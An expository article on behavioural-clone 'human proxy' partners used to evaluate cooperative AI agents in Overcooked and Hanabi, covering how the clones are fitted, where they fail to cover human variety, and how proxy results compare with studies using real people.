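# Human-proxy policies trained on game logs for evaluating cooperative AI agents

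## What a human proxy is and how one is fitted to game records

A human proxy is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that researchers fit to records of people playing a game and then use in place of a human partner. Researchers who build AI agents to work with people need to know how well the agents do so, but recruiting players is slow, costly and hard to repeat under the same conditions. A proxy can play thousands of games at any hour and gives every research group the same partner. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes this substitution as increasingly common and traces it to the kitchen game Overcooked and to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Other research groups have since built proxies for the card game Hanabi and for chess.

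The candidate agent is the agent being tested. A test with a proxy is informative only to the extent that the proxy behaves like the people it replaces. Because people differ, resembling an average player is not enough. Coverage is how much of the range of real human behaviour a proxy, or a set of proxies, reproduces.

### The two cooperative games

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At every timestep, each cook moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with the tile in front, for instance to pick up an onion or set one down. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 timesteps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. Test games commonly last 400 timesteps. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty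 lies in dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way, and it varies with the layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each is better placed for a different job, and in Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel round a loop, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them round it.

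*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names one colour or rank, points out every matching card in the partner's hand, and uses one of eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. If a played card does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all the stacks or loses its third life, or one round after the last card is drawn. The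 score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep the points it had, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues work out that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need. Good teams get round this by inferring why a partner gave a hint. If a partner points to a single red card early in the game, the hint literally means only "this card is red". But the partner would have little reason to mention it unless the card could be played at once, so the player plays it. This is a convention, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect.

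### Why agents trained with their own copies fail with people

The usual way to train an agent for such games is self-play, in which copies of one policy fill every seat and improve together through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise its score. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because an action such as a hint is useful only if the partner interprets it as intended.

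Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, without talking, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two policies trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, because each run settles on one of those nine levers by chance. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never chooses it.

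A policy's self-play score is what it gets when copies of it fill every seat, while a cross-play score is what a team gets when its members come from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

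The same researchers then had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. With a published self-play agent, the players averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. With an agent whose training shuffled the colours at random, so that no colour could take on a private meaning, they averaged 15.75 and lost all three lives in 45%. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. An agent can therefore score respectably in cross-play and still do badly with people, so predicting how it will do with people requires a test partner that draws on human play in some way.

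Agents built on language models also have this problem, although nobody trains them by self-play on these games. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal it with a light bulb, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to show the animal directly. A correct guess by the partner earns 10 points. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, so a player who has never met the partner should show the animal. Many of the models used the light instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither reading had any inherent advantage but chose "cat" anyway, while its partner, GPT-5.2, described "dog" as the natural reading in its reasoning. More capable models did not reliably do better, and some small models played the safe strategy when larger ones did not.

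Clashing conventions only partly explain why self-play agents do badly with unfamiliar partners, and in Overcooked they are perhaps the smaller part of the explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that self-play agents averaged 214 points in Coordination Ring with their own copies and 96 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). In Counter Circuit, the averages were 163 and 59. They then collected positions from games between mismatched agents and used them as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with a different partner, so no shared convention could form, but cross-play scores still rose to 198 in Coordination Ring and 140 in Counter Circuit. Much of the failure had come from agents having no useful response to unfamiliar positions, such as a plate on an unusual counter or a partner arriving two steps late. Coordination Ring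 still had a gap of 71 points between self-play and cross-play because self-play scores had risen too. A candidate agent that does badly with a proxy may therefore have a convention problem or may have trained on too narrow a range of positions, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

### Behavioural cloning

Nearly every human proxy starts with behavioural cloning, which turns game records into a prediction problem. The researcher cuts each recorded game into single decisions. Each decision pairs h, what the player had seen up to that moment, with a, what the player did. A neural network takes h and returns a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the cross-entropy loss over all N decisions as small as possible:

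L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to the action the person took. An action given probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss is much larger when the network gives a very low probability to what the person did. The clone is the policy trained to minimize this loss, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people in the records took each action in that situation.

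The formula does not include the game's score, so a clone copies blunders along with good moves. This is desirable in a human proxy, which is meant to play as people do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats it as a drawback, since even a perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations performs worse than the demonstrator intended.

The choice of h matters, and it differs between proxies. The Overcooked clone of Carroll and colleagues uses only the current state of the kitchen. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent network for its Hanabi clone. The network carries information forward from turn to turn, so the clone's choices depend on everything the player has seen and done since the start of the game.

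The most common check on a clone is action-prediction accuracy, which is how often the clone's most likely action matches the one the person took in games held out of training. Even a good clone is unlikely to reach 100%, because different people do different things in the same position. Accuracy also depends only on which action the clone ranks first. If 51% of players go left and 49% go right, a clone that puts 51% on left and a clone that puts 100% on left have the same accuracy. The second clone has a much worse cross-entropy, and it would also play differently in a game because it would never go right.

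### Training partner and test partner

A clone can serve as a training partner or a test partner. To train a candidate agent with a clone, Carroll and colleagues treated the clone's moves as part of how the kitchen changes from step to step, then used ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. This produces a best response, which is a policy trained to score as high as possible with one fixed partner or set of partners. As a test partner, a clone plays alongside a finished candidate, and the researcher records the score.

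The same clone should not be used both to train a candidate agent and to test it. A best response learns anything that raises the score with its training partner, including ways of exploiting that partner's defects. If a clone freezes whenever a plate lies on a certain counter, the candidate will learn to keep that counter clear, and a test with the same clone will count this as skill in cooperation, even though human partners don't need it. Carroll and colleagues therefore split their recorded games at random into two sets and fitted a separate clone to each, one for training and one for testing. They also trained a "gold standard" agent directly on the test clone. Its score is roughly what a candidate could reach with an exact model of its partner, and the ordinary candidate's shortfall is the performance lost by training with an inexact one.

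Later work has continued this practice. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) splits the same Overcooked records 70/30 and uses the clone trained on the smaller part only for evaluation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses the clone that comes with the Overcooked code as a test partner and has a separate protocol for games with live participants. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues keep their test proxies on a server so other groups cannot tune agents to them.

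Using held-out data stops a candidate from benefiting from quirks of one set of games. But the two clones still share a pool of players, a network design and a fitting method, so a candidate that exploits a fault common to both will pass. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their training clone is very likely closer to the test clone than to a real person.

### Compounding error

Another weakness of using accuracy on held-out games to measure how closely the clone plays like a person is that it tests the clone only in positions that people reached. When the clone plays, its own actions affect which positions come next. One mistake can lead to a position that no recorded player reached, where the clone's prediction is close to a guess and another mistake is more likely.

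*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly a clone's errors can compound. If a clone departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε per step in familiar positions, and errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of departures in a game of T steps is εT. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first error, and every later step is wrong as well. The expected total can then grow with the square of the game's length, up to T²ε. With 400 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, which would be exceptionally accurate for a clone of human play, the expected number of departures per game is 0.4 if errors don't affect later steps and about 70 in the worst case.

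Errors usually do less damage in real games than in this worst case, because a cook who takes a wrong turn can walk back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also proves that with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss above, the shortfall in score grows at most linearly with the game's length. The proof requires that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same position, that one rule covers all timesteps, and that the network can represent that rule. When the demonstrator acts with some randomness, the quadratic growth remains in general. Pooled data from many human players looks random in this sense even if each player always acts the same way in the same position.

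These bounds assume that the clone acts in the same environment that produced the records, in which people played with people, so they miss a source of error that arises when the clone is a test partner. The candidate agent is neither a person nor a clone of one, and it may steer the game into positions missing from the records before the clone has made any mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that in unvisited states the learner has no information about what the expert would do, so its choice is arbitrary. A low score with a proxy can then reflect the proxy's arbitrary choices as much as the candidate's shortcomings.

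Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone plays, an expert records what they would have done in each position it reached, and the researcher adds those answers to the data and refits the clone. This requires an expert who is available during training. The players who produced old game logs can no longer be consulted, and recruiting new ones gives up part of the saving that made a proxy attractive. The later Hanabi work instead uses human-regularised training, which improves a clone by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play.

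### Averaging over people: the circling example

Even a clone with no compounding error can represent a population poorly. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents usually coped with a partner who went round one way on a given part of the task but collided with one who went the other way. People had no fixed preference for either direction. This could be because each person varied their direction or because different people favored different directions, and the two cases call for different proxies.

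In a hypothetical game, half of all players always circle the kitchen clockwise and the other half always anticlockwise. A candidate meets its partner ten times per game, and they collide whenever they are going opposite ways. The candidate starts clockwise, and from the second meeting on it copies the direction its partner took in the first. With a real person, it has an even chance of colliding at the first meeting and never collides after that, so the expected number of collisions per game is 0.5.

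If a clone that looks only at the current state takes the person's place, what the candidate learns at the first meeting is useless at the second. Players in the records went each way half the time at this spot, so the clone that minimises the loss gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and draws afresh at every meeting. The expected number of collisions is therefore 5, which is wrong by a factor of ten even though the clone's probabilities are exactly right.

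The memoryless clone also distorts the comparison between candidates. A rigid candidate that always goes clockwise never collides with half of all people and collides ten times with each of the others, an average of 5. It also averages 5 with the clone, so it gets the same score as a candidate that adapts. The score doesn't show that the rigid candidate fails with half of all people.

A researcher might prefer a steadier clone that always takes its most likely action. If 51% of players go clockwise and 49% go anticlockwise, that clone goes clockwise every time, so the test leaves out how the 49% play. The expected collisions in ten meetings are then as follows.

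| Candidate agent | Real people | Memoryless clone, draws at random | Memoryless clone, most likely action | Ideal clone with memory, draws at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the first meeting | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always clockwise | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Always anticlockwise | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10 | 5.1 |

When tested with the most-likely-action clone, a candidate that fails with nearly half the population gets a perfect result, while the opposite candidate looks useless even though it is almost as good with people.

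The last column shows the effect of memory. If h includes the player's own earlier moves, a clone can learn from the records that players who went clockwise once went clockwise again. It can then pick a direction at random at the first meeting and keep to it. In the even case, the total loss over ten meetings is about 6.9 for a memoryless clone and just over 0.69 for a clone with memory, and action-prediction accuracy rises from 50% to 95%. The clone must still draw its first move at random. If it always takes its most likely action, it will open clockwise in every game, continue clockwise, and again leave out the minority who go the other way.

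Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue from behavioural psychology that people tend to repeat themselves, so their past actions predict later ones. Their model starts with a distribution over possible policies that favours those that score well, then shifts weight to the ones that fit what a player has done so far. They tested it on simulated walkers who went back and forth round an obstacle, each with a usual direction and a set chance of keeping to it. The model predicted the most consistent walkers best. On real Overcooked records, it predicted people's moves nearly as well as a clone fitted to other players' games. A standard model of noisy but goal-directed choice, which cannot update on a player's habits, did no better than chance.

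Laidlaw and Dragan were puzzled that candidates with memory, which could have adapted to a partner's habits, scored about the same as candidates without it. They suspected that policies with memory were harder to train. The circling example suggests another possible explanation. The test partner was a behavioural clone, and if it chose actions from the current state alone, as the clone of Carroll and colleagues does, it had few lasting habits for a candidate to discover.

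The table's assumption that people never give way is unfair to rigid candidates. Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn how a rigid agent moved during a game and step out of its path, which their clone could not do. A clone with memory could reproduce such adjustments only if the game records contain them, and games between two people include few partners who never yield.

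## Overcooked: clones of a few dozen recorded sessions

Carroll and colleagues had built a new kitchen environment, so there were no records of people playing in it. They put the game on a web page and hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Pairs played the five layouts in a fixed order, spending about 1,200 timesteps on each, three times the length of a standard test game.

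The researchers dropped sessions that broke off early and those in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, a floor that ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. They kept 76 sessions, between 12 and 17 per layout. Each layout has about 18,000 timesteps, or 36,000 individual decisions, because each session records two players. The filter makes sense for building a good training partner, but it makes the data less suitable for building a test partner because it removes pairs who got badly in each other's way, and a cooperative agent would presumably have the most trouble with people like that.

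### From sessions to two clones

For each layout, the researchers randomly split the sessions into two groups and cut each session into two single-player records. If the groups were equal, each clone for Forced Coordination learned from six sessions, and so from at most twelve people.

The network has only about 8,700 weights. Its input is a hand-designed list of 64 numbers. Most give the position, relative to the player, of the partner, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving counter, and the nearest pot at each stage of filling and cooking. The rest give the player's own location, which way the cooks face and whether there are empty counters alongside. Two hidden layers of 64 units turn this list into probabilities for the six actions. The researchers trained the network on roughly 15,000 decisions, after holding back 15% of each group for validation. With so few examples,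 the clones would have learned little that carried over to new positions without the hand-designed input. The reinforcement learning agents, which could play as many games as they needed, took the whole kitchen grid as input. The researchers also tried a more elaborate imitation method, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's play from human play, but it did worse in early experiments.

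The researchers trained five versions of each clone from different random seeds and picked one of each by hand. They wanted the test clone to score slightly higher than the training clone, because real people would probably outscore a clone of themselves. Their selection therefore partly determined the gap in skill between the two clones.

The clones' one conspicuous fault was that they sometimes kept repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that makes a clone take a random action when it has been stuck in the same position for three or more consecutive timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on how the clones played.

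The main check on the finished clones was their score when they played with copies of themselves. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of them scored about as well as an average human player. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did much worse. Both layouts reward players for passing things over a counter, which requires the two players to follow the same plan. Even a matching score is weak evidence that a clone plays like a person, because two pairs can reach the same total by playing quite differently.

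### Results with the proxy and with people

Carroll and colleagues paired the test clone with agents trained by self-play, agents from population-based training, the training clone itself, and a best response to the training clone. In population-based training, three agents train with one another and an altered copy of the best replaces the worst. A best-response agent that started out with a competent clone often learned to stand back and let the clone earn the points, so in four of the five layouts the researchers began with self-play and phased the clone in. Each pair played 100 games of 400 timesteps for each of five random seeds.

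The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the training clone, which had only imitated people. The best response generally did better than all of these, though it fell short of the gold standard, the agent trained on the test clone itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while the best response used both. The self-play agents would wait for their partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

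An experiment with planning shows that small differences between clones can matter a lot. The planner searched for a near-optimal sequence of moves given a model of its partner, which was feasible in only two layouts and only if the partner was predictable, so the researchers made the clones always take their most likely action. The planner was paired with the test clone and did well when it used that clone as its model. When it used the training clone instead, which came from the same pool of players, the planner and the test clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

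The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each with one of three partners for all five layouts: a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or the best response. The best response scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Over all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). In some cases, a person paired with the best response scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

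The proxy ranked the agents correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people, unlike the proxy, could adjust to an awkward partner, and that this mainly helped the self-play agents because the best response takes less getting used to.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks. The agents in the two tests were slightly different, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human study and reran only the games with the proxy. They also excluded 41 games, of 300 at most, in which participants made little effort to cook. Many of these players mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). There are good reasons to exclude players who ignore the task, but people do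 also test the limits of an unfamiliar partner. Excluding these games made the human test more like the test with the proxy, whose data had been filtered in a similar way.

It is also unclear whether the best response did well because the clone resembled people. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so a candidate trained with one sees a wider range of positions, and this alone might have helped. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should also have widened the range and had not solved the problem. It became more plausible when Gessler and colleagues later found that varied starting positions recover much of the lost cross-play score without any human data. However, Carroll and colleagues link the best response's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor quality of the clones there. This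 fits the view that resemblance matters, but a clone that plays badly may also expose the candidate to fewer useful positions.

### What three to five sessions can show

Researchers still build proxies from these records in the same way. In 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* used such proxies to test agents trained across many kitchens and partners. Its clones again have two hidden layers of 64 units. The main difference is the 70/30 split (last two columns of the table), which leaves the test clones with less data than Carroll and colleagues gave theirs.

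| Layout | Minimum score to keep a session | Sessions kept by Carroll and colleagues | 2026 sessions, training clone | 2026 sessions, test clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | 13 | 5 |

The 2026 counts total 86 sessions, ten more than Carroll and colleagues kept, presumably because of a looser filter. The test clone for Forced Coordination was still trained on only three sessions, or about 7,200 decisions by at most six people.

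That is enough data for some purposes. A pair that reached the 280-point floor in Asymmetric Advantages delivered at least 14 soups and put at least 42 onions into pots. A few such sessions contain many examples of how people walk to a dispenser, when they go to get a dish, and how much slower they are than a planner.

How well the data captures differences between people depends on the number of players, not the number of decisions. If a share p of all players has some habit, and the data comes from a random sample of n players, the chance that none of them has the habit is (1 − p)ⁿ.

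| Share of players with the habit | Chance that 3 sessions (6 players) miss it | 5 sessions (10 players) | 8 sessions (16 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 18% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 35% | 19% |
| 5% | 74% | 60% | 44% |

A habit shared by one player in ten is more likely than not to be missing from three two-player sessions. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the players as independent, when the two in each session respond to each other. For something a pair does together, such as passing onions over the counter in Counter Circuit, the sample size is the number of sessions. If one pair in five plays that way, the behavior will be missing from five sessions about a third of the time.

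A clone may also fail to reproduce a habit that someone in the data had. As in the circling example, a clone with no memory blends different people's habits into one set of probabilities. The number of players in the records is an upper limit on the proxy's variety, and the clone may fall well below it.

### Cooks who never deliver

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) checked how much of the variety in the recorded human games the clones reproduced. They ran the clones that Carroll and colleagues had released for Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and compared the resulting games with the human ones. They summarized each player's game with two ratios. The self-delivery ratio is the player's share of the soups the team delivered, and the self-cooking ratio is the player's share of the onions the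 team put into pots. A player who does all the cooking and none of the delivering has a self-cooking ratio of 1 and a self-delivery ratio of 0.

When the researchers plotted each game as a point, the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the area that the human games covered. The clones' games lacked some of the ways that real pairs had divided the work.

Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose half of all players deliver every soup and the other half deliver none, and a clone with no memory makes each delivery with probability 0.5. In a game with ten soups, the clone will deliver between two and eight about 98% of the time, so it will almost never behave like either kind of player. Real clones should do somewhat better, because their input includes positions, and a cook's position partly indicates which job they have taken on.

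The comparison is limited because Yu and colleagues judged the overlap by eye, without quantifying it, and because two ratios leave out most of what happens in a kitchen, including routes and timing. Still, the division of labour is one of the main things a cooperative agent has to adapt to.

The gap seems to affect which agents look good. Yu and colleagues proposed Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of partners, half of which have invented preferences, such as liking to pick up dishes or disliking delivering soup. They compared it with Maximum Entropy Population training, in which all the partners pursue the game's score but the training encourages them to differ. The two methods performed similarly with the released clones, but often differed much more with scripted partners that had one fixed habit.

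| Test partner | Layout | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Maximum Entropy Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released clone | Asymmetric Advantages | 300.3 | 291.7 |
| Released clone | Coordination Ring | 160.0 | 161.8 |
| Released clone | Counter Circuit | 107.4 | 108.8 |
| Script: only puts onions in pots | Asymmetric Advantages | 376.8 | 330.5 |
| Script: keeps putting onions on counters | Counter Circuit | 107.5 | 88.9 |
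| Script: keeps putting dishes on counters | Counter Circuit | 78.5 | 53.0 |

(The clone scores are for the candidate in the first of the two starting positions.)

Yu and colleagues attribute the small differences in the first three rows to the clones' limited range. This is plausible, but the scripts aren't neutral either. The same researchers wrote them, and their method prepares a candidate for partners like these, with one strong preference, though they made sure that no script matched a partner in the training pool. The scripts also don't show how many real players pile dishes on counters. The scores do show that two agents can look equal with the clones and differ by almost half with another partner.

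### Clones that stand still

A clone could match people on both of those ratios and still spend most of the game doing nothing. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) found that 58% of the actions in the human records were "do nothing", and that clones fitted to those records stayed in one place most of the time. They suspect that the recorded games gave people too little time to react between timesteps.

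A policy that never does anything would be right 58% of the time, so action-prediction accuracy is nearly useless as a check on these clones. An accuracy of 60% would be barely better than that policy, even though it is well above chance with six possible actions.

Whether the proxy's frequent standing still is an error depends on what the proxy is for. If candidate agents will later play live with people at the same game speed, those people will presumably pause just as often, and the proxy should too. If the live game is slower, the proxy is too passive. The pauses may also come in the wrong places. A person who stops to think soon moves on, but a clone whose only input is the current state has the same action probabilities at every step until something in the kitchen changes. If it always takes its most likely action and that action is to wait, it will wait until its partner does something.

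Carroll and colleagues dealt with the problem through their rule about random actions. The 2023 paper on the PECAN training method kept that rule and also removed the stand-still action from the clone's choices. Mahlau and colleagues did the same to compare their results with PECAN's.

These repairs make the clone more active but less like the people in the records. If people paused independently at each timestep with a probability of 58%, about a fifth of three-timestep runs would contain no action (0.58³ ≈ 0.2). Real pauses probably cluster, which would make long ones more common. The rule for stuck clones must therefore interrupt many pauses of a length that was normal for people. Removing the stand-still action is more drastic, because the proxy then never makes the choice people made most often. Mahlau and colleagues report that their agent, Albatross, scored 37.6% more than PECAN on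 average with a proxy that never chooses to stand still. The comparison may well be fair, but it is weaker evidence of how either agent would do with partners who pause as often as the people in the data.

### Unit tests for unusual kitchens

The checks on clones are meant to find human behaviour that a proxy lacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) instead staged unusual situations by hand to see how candidates would cope. They had first tried testing with people, but players differed so much that only a huge sample would have given a clear result. They based their alternative on unit tests from software engineering, which pair an unusual input with the output a program should give.

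The researchers listed situations that a good partner should be able to handle and turned each into specific starting positions in which the right response was obvious. They then watched and played with trained agents to find more. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual states.** There may be a finished soup on a counter, or far more objects lying around than usual, or the agent may be holding the wrong thing. It should deal with this whoever its partner is.
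- **Unusual partners.** The partner may be blocking a dispenser, or may insist on walking through the spot where the agent is standing. The agent should fetch the object from a counter instead, or get out of the way.
- **Partners the agent can only recognise over time.** The partner may have stopped moving altogether or may be acting at random, and the agent should notice and take over the partner's jobs.

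Each test had several versions, with people and objects in slightly different positions, because a learned policy can pass one version and fail another that looks equivalent. The agent's score was the share of 50 attempts in which it did the right thing within a time limit.

Knott and colleagues designed four new layouts and collected 118 more sessions for them, 28 to 31 per layout. This was nearly twice as many per layout as Carroll and colleagues had, but still too few to fit a separate clone to each player. The 20 clones in the "population" that Knott and colleagues used to train agents all learned from the same games and differed only in their random seeds, so each agent trained with 20 versions of much the same blend of players.

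For comparison, the researchers calculated each agent's average reward with 20 validation partners. Ten were clones fitted to held-out games, and ten were hand-built planners that choose a task, such as delivering a soup, and then work towards it. The researchers could adjust how far ahead a planner looked and how readily it gave way. These partners were more varied than a single clone, but testing with them still missed a good deal.

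No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. Higher scores were possible, since a planner at its most capable settings scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on partners that require memory. Some of the agents' failures were surprisingly basic. For example, a few irrelevant dishes on a counter could make an agent fail.

Unit-test scores and average reward sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Knott and colleagues started training games from positions in the human records, the agents generally did better on the unit tests. Average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. Judged by reward alone, the change would have seemed useless or harmful. Agents trained with a single planner earned almost the same reward as those trained with a single clone, but handled unusual states better.

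A proxy score can depend heavily on how closely the test partners resemble the training partners. Training with a mixture of clones and planners raised the average reward considerably compared with training with clones alone, but hardly changed the overall result on the unit tests. Knott and colleagues think the reward most likely rose because the validation partners were also a mixture of clones and planners.

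The tests measure the candidate agent, not the proxy, but they show which failures an evaluation can miss when its test partners cover too few behaviors. An agent that cannot cope with a partner who leaves the keyboard loses no points if no test partner ever does so. The clones of Carroll and colleagues could not imitate such a partner even by accident, because the rule for stuck clones makes them move again after three timesteps.

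A low score on the tests is harder to interpret, because the tests are better at finding faults than at estimating how much those faults would matter. The researchers chose the situations, left out those with no clear right answer, and added some after seeing where trained agents went wrong, so the set probably overrepresents these agents' weaknesses. A pass rate of 65% does not mean that an agent would fail 35% of the time with people, because people may rarely create the situations tested.

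### Why researchers still use them

The case for using the clones despite their many known faults is mainly practical. Once the games have been recorded, a network of 8,700 weights takes very little compute to train or run, and it can play with every new version of an agent. A research group can therefore try dozens of ideas before paying any participants.

The other advantage is that everyone can use the same partner, which should make scores easier to compare than results from human studies with different participants, instructions and payments. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with a partner it has never played with. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) called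 the Carroll clone "widely used" and tested their own agents with it as well as with 130 participants.

A shared test partner helps distinguish better engineering from easier participants, as results from Yu and colleagues show. With the released clone in the first position of Asymmetric Advantages, the best published score had been 141. Their own version of Maximum Entropy Population training, an existing method, scored 292 with the same clone. In Counter Circuit, the score rose from 55 to 109. Their version gave the agent a memory, more than doubled the number of training partners and learned from games with many partners at once. These choices affected the score far more than the differences between the competing methods in their own comparison.

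"The human proxy" often differs between papers, so two papers that report scores with it may have little more in common than the original sessions. Mahlau and colleagues point out that the game has changed over the years, and it is often unclear which version a paper used. A newer version lets cooks start heating a pot before all the ingredients are in, which produces a worthless soup and makes the game much harder to learn. Yu and colleagues went back to the 2019 code for three layouts so that the released clones would still work. The 2026 paper fits new clones to its own split of the records, and others have removed the clone's ability to stand still.

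Sharing a test partner also makes it easier to tune agents to it. A research group can benefit from the quirks of a public test clone without training on it, by choosing the version of an agent that scores best with it. If groups do this over several years and many papers, the test partner can become more like a training partner.

The clones are most convincing when used as Carroll and colleagues first used them, to distinguish agents that could work only with agents like themselves from agents that could work with other partners. That difference was large and persisted when people replaced the clones. Many later studies compare agents that already do reasonably well with the clone. A ten-point lead in such a comparison could easily disappear or reverse with a partner who never delivers a soup.

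## Overcooked: when real people replace the proxy

Since the study by Carroll and colleagues, several groups have tested the same agents with both simulated partners and people. Game lengths and scoring differ between these studies, so the agents' rankings are the most useful thing to compare.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to train a good partner for people without using any human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents by self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, but they settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The method keeps three versions of each agent: one untrained, one saved at about half its final score, and one fully trained. These 96 partners represent people with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then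 trains as a best response to the whole pool. The partners no longer learn at this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers compared this agent with three others: a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 trained together, and a best response to a clone. They wrote their own version of the kitchen game and recorded five sessions in each of the five layouts. They fitted a training clone to half of this data and a test clone to the other half, so each clone had the equivalent of two and a half sessions per layout.

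The Fictitious Co-Play agent and the test clone delivered an average of 10.6 soups in 540 timesteps, more than any other agent did with the same partner. The best response to the training clone delivered more soups than the self-play agent but fewer than Fictitious Co-Play, even though it was the only agent that had trained with a partner much like the test clone.

The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Fictitious Co-Play again did significantly better than each of the other three agents, and the best response to the clone again beat self-play (p < .001 for each comparison). The best response to the clone and the population-trained agent delivered about the same number of soups.

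Results with the test clone also matched results with people on a design choice. When the researchers removed the untrained and half-trained partners from the training pool, the agent's score with the clone fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and people also did much worse with that agent (p < .001). It did especially badly with low-skill partners, delivering 1.0 soup per game with an untrained partner, compared with 8.6 for the agent trained with the full pool.

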